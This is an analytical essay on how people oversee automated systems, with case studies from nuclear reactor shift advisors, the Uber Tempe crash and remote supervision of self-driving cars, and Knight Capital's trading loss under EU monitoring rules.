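By 1984 the NRC's staff had drafted a policy that would let a senior reactor operator, who is licensed to direct other operators, also serve as the advisor. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported this option in *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984). It hoped that higher qualifications would bring better rewards and status and so attract more capable people to control rooms. In an earlier letter on the NRC staff's plans, the committee had acknowledged that merging the posts meant moving away from an advisor independent of the operations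 staff.

David Ward, the committee's acting chairman, wanted to go further and eventually abolish the advisor. He preferred a shift supervisor with an engineering degree, who would know enough to diagnose an emergency and have the authority to act on it. He wrote that a separate engineer would be a "back-seat driver". For deeper technical help, he favoured a plant engineering group that was always on call.

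Another member, Jesse Ebersole, opposed merging because he thought crews needed someone with a different perspective. He cited the crash of an Air Florida airliner into Washington's 14th Street bridge, which he believed a third person in the cockpit would have prevented. He accepted that some advisors were so inexperienced that they might do more harm than good, and suspected that this had made merging look attractive.

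NRC staff checked this claim by phoning the investigator in charge of the Air Florida case. He said the investigation had concluded that a third crew member would not have prevented the crash. The NRC (1984) reported this in its reply to Ebersole and also cited a presidential task force, which found in 1981 that safety did not justify a third crew member on new jets.

That reply dealt fairly with Ebersole's example but was weaker against his argument. A two-person cockpit still has one pilot whose job is to monitor the other, whereas merging the posts removes the only person in the control room who has no part in running the plant. The third crew member in older airliners was a poor model for the advisor, because flight engineers operated the aircraft's systems. The staff conceded that an advisor in a merged post would find it harder to keep a "diverse" perspective, but they expected her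 operating experience and the crew's greater willingness to accept her advice to make up for this.

Ward and Ebersole's underlying disagreement was about why a crew might need an engineer. A supervisor with a degree can supply technical knowledge that the crew lacks. But if the crew has settled on a mistaken explanation of what the plant is doing, a better-educated supervisor may accept it too, and someone who isn't committed to that explanation could help more. At Three Mile Island, the person who suspected the valve was another supervisor, presumably with much the same training as the crew he joined. That supports Ebersole, though it is only one case.

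### The 1985 policy

The commissioners approved the final policy on 25 September 1985. It let plants choose either arrangement, and even use different ones on different shifts:

| | Merged post | Separate post |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | A senior operator who already counts towards the required crew | An additional person, who doesn't need an operator's licence |
| Qualifications | A senior operator's licence, the advisor's training, and either a professional engineer's licence or a degree in engineering, engineering technology or a physical science | The advisor's training and a suitable degree or the equivalent |
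| Work on an ordinary shift | Directing or operating the plant | Reviewing plant logs, joining shift handovers and keeping track of the plant's condition |
| Main argument for it | One person has both engineering knowledge and operating experience, and the crew is more likely to trust her | The person assessing an accident is not also running the plant |

The NRC preferred the merged post. In *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift (Generic Letter No. 86-04)* (1986), it told plants that it eventually wanted the shift supervisor to hold that post, which would mean the same person gave the orders and was assigned to question them.

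The NRC encouraged plants that kept a separate advisor to give her a more active role. She was to rotate and train with a shift and do the routine work in the table. This would give her an up-to-date picture of the plant before anything went wrong, and something to do besides watch.

In 1989 the NRC considered requiring all senior operators to have degrees, but only urged plants to help their staff obtain them. It also praised advisors for providing "an independent engineering and accident assessment capability", although its preferred arrangement made them less independent.

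### Merged and separate advisors in practice

The NRC surveyed plants in May 1991, after several incidents raised doubts about how they were using their advisors. The results are in a January 1992 staff paper attached to *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader* (Partlow, 1992), a letter to the Vermont Yankee plant. Although the NRC preferred merged posts, only 32 reactors relied entirely on them, while 79 had separate advisors.

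Reviews of incidents suggested that senior operators who also served as the advisor could struggle to do both jobs. When one stepped back to advise, the crew might have too few people left to direct the work, read out procedures and handle the controls. Some plants also gave that operator extra tasks, such as notifying the authorities.

The crew is most likely to need an independent assessment in an emergency, when it can least spare the merged advisor from her other work. Suppose a pipe starts leaking at 3 a.m. The supervisor gives orders, two operators adjust the controls and the advisor reads out the emergency procedure. Unless she stops reading and someone else takes over the procedure, nobody is free to consider whether the crew has misunderstood the leak.

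Separate advisors had different problems. At 15 reactors they had no significant part in the shift's normal work, and at 20 they were only on call. Some were on call for 24 hours at a time and slept at the plant. An on-call advisor generally had to reach the control room within ten minutes of an abnormal event, but would arrive without knowing what the crew had seen and done.

Many plants also trained advisors separately from their crews, and at several the staff seemed to lack confidence in them. This was a serious weakness because the advisors relied on persuasion. Some plants had advisors report to managers outside operations. The NRC's staff thought this might make the advisors more objective, but warned that the crew still had to accept their advice. An organisation that appoints a separate overseer therefore has to protect her independence without isolating her from the people she advises.

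### Advisors sent to do other jobs

Vermont Yankee's advisor also led its fire brigade. The company argued that this made the best use of the advisor's expertise. The NRC's staff disagreed, because a fire could cause the kind of reactor problem that the advisor was there to assess. Even so, Partlow told the company that the NRC would take no further action for now, since it was reviewing its whole policy on advisors.

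At another plant, Yankee-Rowe in Massachusetts, lightning struck the switchyard shortly before midnight on 15 June 1991. The strike started a fire, cut off outside power and normal telephone service, and shut down the reactor. Two of the five members of the fire brigade could not go to the fire because the crew needed them to start an emergency pump. Once the plant was initially stable, the supervisor sent the advisor to another part of the site to phone the plant manager. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-77* (1991) described the event and warned all plants about short-staffed shifts.

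The phone call may have done no harm, since the worst was apparently over. But it shows how easily a busy supervisor can use an advisor as extra staff. A separate job title does not prevent this if the shift has too few people for its other work.

In 1993 the NRC warned plants again about advisors who also had to serve as fire brigade leaders or communicators. It also commissioned a study of staffing at seven plants, including walk-throughs of specific accidents. According to the NRC's *Issue 175*, the study found that plants had no systematic way of deciding how many people they needed, but NRC staff saw too little basis for new industry-wide requirements. The NRC closed the issue in 1996 without making new rules.

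The evidence on merged posts is limited. According to *Task HF1*, an entry in the NRC's list of safety issues, the agency had planned to evaluate how well the 1985 policy worked. The 1991 survey counted how many plants organised the post each way, and the incident reviews described what went wrong in particular cases, but neither compared how often merged and separate advisors caught a crew's mistake. The findings show plausible ways each arrangement could fail, but not which is safer.

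The temporary post has lasted more than 40 years. According to Doane, every operating power reactor in the United States still had an advisor on shift in 2021, either in a separate job or in one merged with another. At many plants, advisors also made independent checks outside emergencies, such as whether equipment met the terms of the plant's licence or whether an event had to be reported.

Many companies fill the post with licensed senior operators, though the rules don't require it. If that operator is not also part of the required crew, she brings the operating experience the NRC wanted from merging the roles but doesn't have to run the plant on that shift. This seems a better compromise than either of the arrangements that caused trouble in 1991, although it requires an extra senior operator on every shift.

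### A reactor designed to do without the advisor

NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors, wants to run up to 12 of them from one control room. Its first plan had a crew of six, including an advisor, according to a letter on the plan published by the NRC. Its later plan has two senior operators, one reactor operator and no advisor. The company had a commercial reason for the change, since three fewer people on duty around the clock would cut about 13 full-time jobs, assuming a 40-hour week.

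Much of NuScale's case is that software can do the advisor's work. In existing control rooms, the advisor typically has to combine readings from many instruments to judge whether critical safety functions are being maintained in an emergency. NuScale's software monitors these functions continuously for every reactor, alerts the crew to any change and directs them to the right procedure.

The reactors also need much less from their operators. In the accidents that the design must withstand, automatic systems keep each reactor safe for at least 72 hours without human action. For more extreme accidents, NuScale identified only two important operator actions, both fairly simple.

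NuScale then tested three-person crews in a simulator on the same scenarios it had used for crews of six. The NRC's staff watched recordings and concluded that the smaller crews performed the advisor's former tasks adequately, had an acceptable workload and understood well what the reactors were doing. The staff approved the plan in May 2021, as Shaver (2021) records in *NuScale Power, LLC Submittal of the Approved Version of NuScale Topical Report*. The approval covers only this design, and a company that wants to use the plan must still request exemptions from the usual staffing rules.

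One of NuScale's arguments is weak. NuScale found that most of the advisor's tasks were oversight tasks that duplicated the control room supervisor's, but a second check always duplicates the first to some extent, and that is how it catches mistakes. The NRC's staff answered that the second senior operator could assess events independently and advise the supervisor. However, that operator also has a reactor operator's duties and the same training as the supervisor. This repeats the combined arrangement, with the weaknesses the NRC's staff described in 1992.

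If the software wrongly showed that a reactor was being cooled, it could mislead all three people at once, as the valve light misled the crew at Three Mile Island. The simulator tests could not rule this out because they used scenarios that NuScale had prepared.

The 72 hours are a much better argument for removing the advisor. A crew that has days to discover a mistake can call in engineers who were not there when it was made, and who can bring the fresh judgment the advisor was supposed to provide. The case therefore depends mainly on how slowly the reactor can become dangerous. It would not apply to a plant where the crew had to act within minutes, however good the displays were.

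### The 2026 licensing rule

The NRC has now made this kind of case-by-case decision part of its regulations. In March 2026 it completed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Companies can choose whether to use the rules, which took effect on 29 April, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

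The older rules prescribe a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. Under Part 53, a company proposes its own staff numbers, positions and qualifications, and the NRC decides whether to approve them. For plants that rely on operators to help control an accident, the eCFR text requires the company to support its plan with studies of how people will do the work. Plants that can control accidents without human help must still have enough staff to monitor their reactors continually, and someone must be responsible for the plant at all times.

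Under a requirement described in NRC staff guidance, a company must also explain how the shift will have access to engineering expertise in all conditions, in case the crew meets a situation that its training and procedures don't cover. This doesn't necessarily keep an engineer in the control room, since one on call could presumably meet the requirement, much as Ward suggested in 1984. The NRC's experience with on-call advisors suggests that relying on one would work only where the crew can safely wait for the engineer to catch up.

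One member of the public wanted Part 53 to require a single manager on every shift with authority over all operations, arguing that senior operators would be too busy with the reactor to do that job as well. The NRC (2026) rejected this as "overly restrictive" and said it would consider how each plant divides responsibilities when it reviews that plant's application. It also confirmed that one operator's licence can cover similar reactors at different sites if the same company holds the licences for all of them.

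The rules for existing plants may change too. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, K&L Gates, describes Part 53 as one piece of a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations under a presidential order.

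## Automated cars: from the safety driver to the remote supervisor

NuScale's crews would have days to correct a mistake, but a car on a city street can become dangerous within seconds. Companies that test automated cars have therefore often put a safety driver behind the wheel. As both operator and overseer, the safety driver watches the software drive and takes over if it goes wrong.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash and the decisions that led to it.

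### From two people in the car to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other sat beside the driver with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, after fitting the cars with a tablet that made note-taking simpler. The company told investigators this was an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars.

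The remaining person had to watch the road and the software, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They also had to take over in an emergency and record unusual events on the tablet. Recording an event while the car was moving took only one or two touches, but the driver had to look away from the road to do it.

Uber had not appointed the second person mainly to check the driver, but the NTSB concluded that by removing that person, Uber lost someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to pay attention. A driver is also presumably less likely to watch television when a colleague is in the next seat.

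### The last six seconds

The car's own records show what the software did before the crash, and a camera facing inwards shows where the driver was looking:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no conflict | Still looking down |
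| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

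The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane, when she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its safety drivers routinely encountered them.

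Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause also gave the driver time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. By then it was too late to prevent the crash, so the software didn't brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

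The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had removed both a second person and an automatic brake, and relied on one driver to make up for them.

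That driver could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Investigators who visited at the same time of night found that the streetlights lit her path well enough, although the road looks very dark in the car's video.

### Where the driver was looking

The driver looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

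The safety driver's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such activity. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers later said the show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a work phone with a messaging program that Uber staff used. In either case she wasn't watching the road, but if her lawyers were right, Uber's messages may have contributed to the distraction.

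The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system poorly when it rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Choosing to stream a show goes well beyond the vigilance decrement, in which attention fades even when a person is trying to watch. But the two are related, because a job that requires constant attention and gives someone almost nothing to do makes entertainment more tempting.

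### Uber's oversight of its drivers

Before the crash, Uber could already check whether its drivers were watching the road, because a camera in the car recorded their glances. In Tempe, 16 supervisors were responsible for 254 drivers. They rarely looked at the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy this way. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

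Those 18 cases were a warning that the problem went beyond one person. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of the Tempe driver before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, Uber had the equipment for systemic oversight but hardly used it.

Uber's self-driving division also had no safety department. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, acted as safety manager, so the person in charge of the tests also had to judge whether they were too dangerous.

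Arizona placed few requirements on companies testing automated cars. An order issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that the cars could reach a safe state if the software failed. Uber was exempt because it kept a safety driver in the car, although the state had not checked how well Uber's drivers did their job.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, and this time the second person's duties included watching the road and the software. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also created a safety department and moved driver training into it, away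 from the teams that developed and tested the software.

Uber also changed the software, keeping Volvo's emergency braking on and removing the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber changed the staffing, software and speed together, we can't tell from its later record how much safety the second person added.

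### Criminal charges and the moral crumple zone

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision on charges to another county. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons in her letter (Polk, 2019). Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

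Her lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. That was not quite true, because Uber had also given her the second employee's note-taking, although she was not taking notes at the time.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the crash to explain how the nearest human can get the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over a system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This is similar to the worry that doctors will become "liability sinks" for medical AI.

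Elish's earlier examples include the operators at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission concluded that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor, although the control room had given the operators misleading information. Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

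The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly. The operators at Three Mile Island were studying their instruments, whereas the Tempe driver was not watching the road and could probably have stopped the car if she had been. Elish, who wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation, does not deny that the driver's conduct mattered, but asks whether it is reasonable to give anyone a job waiting to take over in an emergency, when research has long shown that people do this badly. Uber created that job and made it harder, but only the driver faced charges.

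Some accidents do not produce a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. Its display led technicians to believe that it had not delivered the dose, and they had no way to notice the fault. Months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time newspapers reported the overdoses. Elish infers that the nearest human is more likely to take the blame when an accident becomes public at once and that person appears to have been able to prevent it. Both conditions apply to a safety driver who is filmed during a crash.

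People outside the car can take the blame too. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. Elish noticed a similar pattern with Google's cars and suggested that cautious software might surprise the drivers behind, who are then officially at fault. A safety driver could not establish this from a single trip because it requires comparing many crashes. This is a good reason to have systemic oversight as well as a person in each car.

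### German and British law when nobody drives

According to Elish, Google decided that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a human in difficult situations, so it changed its programme. A person outside the car can still oversee it when it has no driver. Germany and Britain have both passed laws for such remote oversight, but they assign responsibility differently.

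Germany's Road Traffic Act creates the post of technical supervisor, who must be an individual, not a company, and can deactivate the vehicle while it is running and approve manoeuvres for it. Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren* says that under the law as planned, the supervisor takes the driver's place and may work from a control centre. The vehicle still plans and does all the steering itself.

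Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. The car stops and proposes the manoeuvre, the supervisor checks the camera images and approves it, and the car steers around the van. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a gate for that manoeuvre and a switch for the whole journey. German law distinguishes this supervisor from someone who steers a car remotely, who counts as its driver.

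Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes between journeys with and without a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could control it but is not doing so while the software drives. On a journey without one, a licensed company must deal with any problems. The Act calls this company an "operator", although the term does not mean the person working with the system. A separate organisation, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

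| | German technical supervisor | British user-in-charge | British licensed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A person outside the vehicle | A person in the vehicle | A company with staff outside the vehicle |
| Main duties | Assess and approve manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle when necessary, contact passengers if it stops itself for safety | Take over when the vehicle asks | Detect and respond to problems during the journey |
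| Qualifications | A technical qualification, training on the vehicle and a driving licence | A driving licence and fitness to drive | A licence, with detailed conditions left to regulations |
| Status | In the Road Traffic Act since 2021, with detailed rules since 2022 | Passed in May 2024, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | The same |

A car like Uber's would not qualify for authorisation as self-driving under the British Act, because a vehicle does not legally travel autonomously if someone has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately. While an authorised system is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but she can lose that immunity if she ignores a request to take over. She may therefore look away from the road, unlike a safety driver. She still faces the problem Bainbridge described, having to take over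 without a current understanding of the situation, so her safety depends on how much warning the car gives.

The Tempe case shows an advantage of licensing companies. Uber decided how many people sat in the car and how often supervisors checked the videos, and no driver could have changed either. A regulator that can suspend a company's licence can influence those decisions. But a company may leave it unclear which employee must respond to a particular car. Germany avoids this by requiring a person in a specified role, though that person could become another moral crumple zone if her employer gives her too many cars to supervise.

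German law gives duties to the manufacturer and the vehicle's keeper as well as to the supervisor, as the legal reference site Verkehrslexikon shows. The Bundesrat's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022) contains the detailed rules, which include a full inspection every 90 days.

The digital industry association Bitkom wants to loosen these duties. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls the fixed 90-day interval disproportionate and a test drive before operation unnecessary, because automated vehicles continuously diagnose their own faults. This may be right for faults the vehicle can detect, but an inspection is most useful when the diagnostic system itself has failed.

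### Remote assistance at Waymo

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, carries passengers in the United States with nobody at the wheel. When it is unclear how one of its cars should proceed, the car can send a query to a remote assistance agent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. At that time, the company's 3,000 vehicles gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

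Waymo's remote agents can advise a car but cannot steer or drive it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that responds to crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. That team can move it forward only at 2 mph, according to a company letter summarised in Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. The letter also says that agents help only when a car requests it, that the car can reject their advice, and that agents do not passively monitor live video.

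On that description, an agent can usually only advise, like the nuclear plants' shift technical advisor, so she is neither a gate nor a switch. Unlike that advisor, she advises software, and only when it requests help. She is therefore unlikely to catch an error that the software makes with high confidence, because nothing would trigger a request. Uber's software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, so a similar system would have had little time to request help.

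The agent's advice can also make things worse. School Bus Fleet reports that a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent an agent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The car relied on the agent's wrong answer and illegally passed a bus with its stop sign extended, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Seven companies had assured the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This case shows that a car can't always detect dangerous advice, since it requests help when its software is uncertain.

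Waymo's delay figures cover only part of an agent's response time. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for an agent abroad. At 45 mph, a car travels about five metres in 250 milliseconds. The agent then needs time to look at the images, understand the scene and answer. Waymo says its software resolves most requests before a human responds. That is reassuring if the software is usually right, but it also means the human often has no influence on what the car does.

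About half of the agents work in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to have a local driving licence, checks their driving records and tests them for drugs. The senator's office objects that they haven't passed an American driving test. It also asks whether the agent in the school bus case had a US licence, but doesn't answer it. A US licence would be useful evidence that an agent knows the road rules, but not that she can judge a scene quickly from a camera feed.

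### How many cars one person can watch

Waymo's figures work out to about 43 vehicles per agent. The true number is probably lower, because not every vehicle is on the road at once. If the company told its agents to watch the cars continuously, an agent who looked at each of 43 cars for one second in turn would see each car once every 43 seconds.

In Tempe, an attentive driver would have had at most about four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The chance that an agent's next look at a car begins during a four-second danger is 4 divided by the number of cars she watches, up to a maximum of 100%:

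| Cars per person | Time between looks at the same car | Chance of a look during a four-second danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100% |
| 3 | 3 seconds | 100% |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 40% |
| 43 | 43 seconds | 9% |

These figures overstate the agent's chances because they assume that she understands each scene at a glance, never tires and needs no time to act. With three cars, she might not look at the right one until only a second was left. If half of Waymo's vehicles were parked, she would have about 21 cars, and the chance would still be only 19%.

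Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to a commentary quoted by Human Progress, but have since loosened the rule. A ratio of one to three allows some real-time oversight. At one to 43, even the best-trained agent can't provide real-time oversight of dangers that develop in seconds. The car has to handle those itself, and people can help with slower problems or look for patterns across many trips. The coordinators planned for American drone fleets would face the same limit.

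The ratio of cars to agents matters less when the cars request help. If each of 43 cars requested help once an hour and each request took a minute, an agent would be busy for 43 minutes of every hour. Waymo could share the requests among all its agents, so a car would rarely wait long. But if a power cut switched off a city's traffic lights, many cars might request help at once. Waiting would be safe in a parking space, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction could block an ambulance.

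The commentary takes Waymo's ratio as evidence that the company's software handles the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio is fair evidence of how much help the cars request, but it doesn't show how often they failed to request help when they should have. Crash records and reviews of ordinary trips would be better evidence of those failures.

### What the companies disclose

The request rate in this example is invented, and nobody outside the companies can replace it with a real one. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to disclose it. The figure would be useful, but regulators would need to interpret it carefully, because a high rate might mean that a car is unreliable or that it sensibly requests help whenever its software is uncertain. If a regulator rewarded low rates, a company could meet the target by making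 its cars request help less often when the software is uncertain.

The companies' other answers showed that their arrangements differ widely. Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, which makes them temporary drivers. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent limit for remote advice. Several companies said their cars pull over or otherwise reach a safe state if they lose contact with remote staff. That protects passengers only if the car can find a safe place to stop without help.

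When Senator Edward J. Markey's office published its findings in 2026, no US federal standards covered remote assistance. His office said he would introduce a bill to set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications and the delay in their connection to the cars. The bill would also require companies to report on their remote operations. The announcement does not mention a limit on the number of vehicles per remote worker.

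## Algorithmic trading: the trader and an independent monitor

In algorithmic trading, a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The software may or may not use AI, and its mistakes cost money instead of injuring people. It can do a great deal of damage before anyone works out what is wrong, so EU law requires both the trader in charge of it and a risk team that doesn't report to that trader to monitor it while it runs. The best-known example of such damage is the American broker Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute fault.

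### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events of 1 August 2012 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code in SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, so the setting still started Power Peg on that server.

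Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

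If the trades and the eventual loss had built up at a steady rate, stopping SMARS earlier would have had these results:

| SMARS stopped after | Trades | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | 444,000 | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

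The real rate was uneven, so the first three rows are approximate. Still, someone who understood the problem and stopped the program in five minutes would probably have saved the company most of the money.

### The people who could have stopped it

The first chance to prevent the loss was to have a second technician check the installation. Knight had no rule requiring this, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server.

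The next chance to find the fault came on the morning itself. From about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. At the average rate, Knight would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. However, the monitoring screen didn't display the limits or sound an alarm, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from.

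That left the technology team, which tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC said Knight had needed clear guidance for these employees on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

An independent monitor would not have solved Knight's problem just by watching the same screen, because it showed late figures with no limits beside them. She would have helped most if she had been allowed to disconnect SMARS first and diagnose the problem later. An automatic limit would have been even faster. Knight had one that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when their results went beyond set limits, but SMARS had nothing similar.

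Knight had also missed the danger in its slower reviews. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had accidentally used test data to trade in the live market, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its systems could send other mistaken orders. In its compliance reviews, Knight never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, Knight's real-time and systemic oversight both failed.

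Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### Two monitors under EU law

Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires live monitoring of all a firm's algorithmic trading for signs of disorder whenever the firm is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must either the firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function that the firm sets up for the purpose.

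The text that the European Commission adopted in 2016 required monitoring by the trader, the risk management function "or" an independent function, so a firm could have argued that the trader alone was enough. In March 2017, the *Corrigendum to Commission delegated regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2017) added "and" after the trader, which made a second monitor mandatory. The corrected rule has applied since 3 January 2018. A legal database entry for the regulation lists no amendments, and Britain kept the same wording of this requirement after it left the EU.

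The rule has the trader both operate and oversee the algorithm, and adds a separate risk monitor, who can notice different things. Suppose an algorithm is meant to buy 50,000 shares but keeps buying after reaching that number. The trader is better placed to recognise the mistake because he knows the target, but he may be tempted to let the algorithm run in the hope that the price will rise and he can sell the extra shares without admitting the error. The risk monitor may not know the target, but she can see that the position has passed its limit. It is also easier for her to insist on stopping because she has no trade of her own to defend.

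Neither the trader nor the monitor has to rely on watching a screen to find a problem, because the monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. This partly answers Bainbridge's objection that people can't keep watch for long. Five seconds is still a long time for a program like SMARS, which averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so the regulation also requires automatic controls that block orders with an unusual price or size. Another control must disable a trading system after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a control might well have stopped Power Peg before anyone read an alert.

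Article 12 requires every firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. This can't reverse a completed trade, so it would have done nothing about the shares Knight had already bought. A firm must also stop the algorithm from sending new orders, and the regulation requires arrangements for this.

The regulation doesn't specify whether the trader or the risk monitor should cancel the orders. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to contact someone who does, and the firm must have a policy on its use. A good policy would let either the trader or the risk monitor act alone. If both had to agree, a trader who wanted to wait could block the cancellation, and if the policy didn't name anyone, each might leave it to the other.

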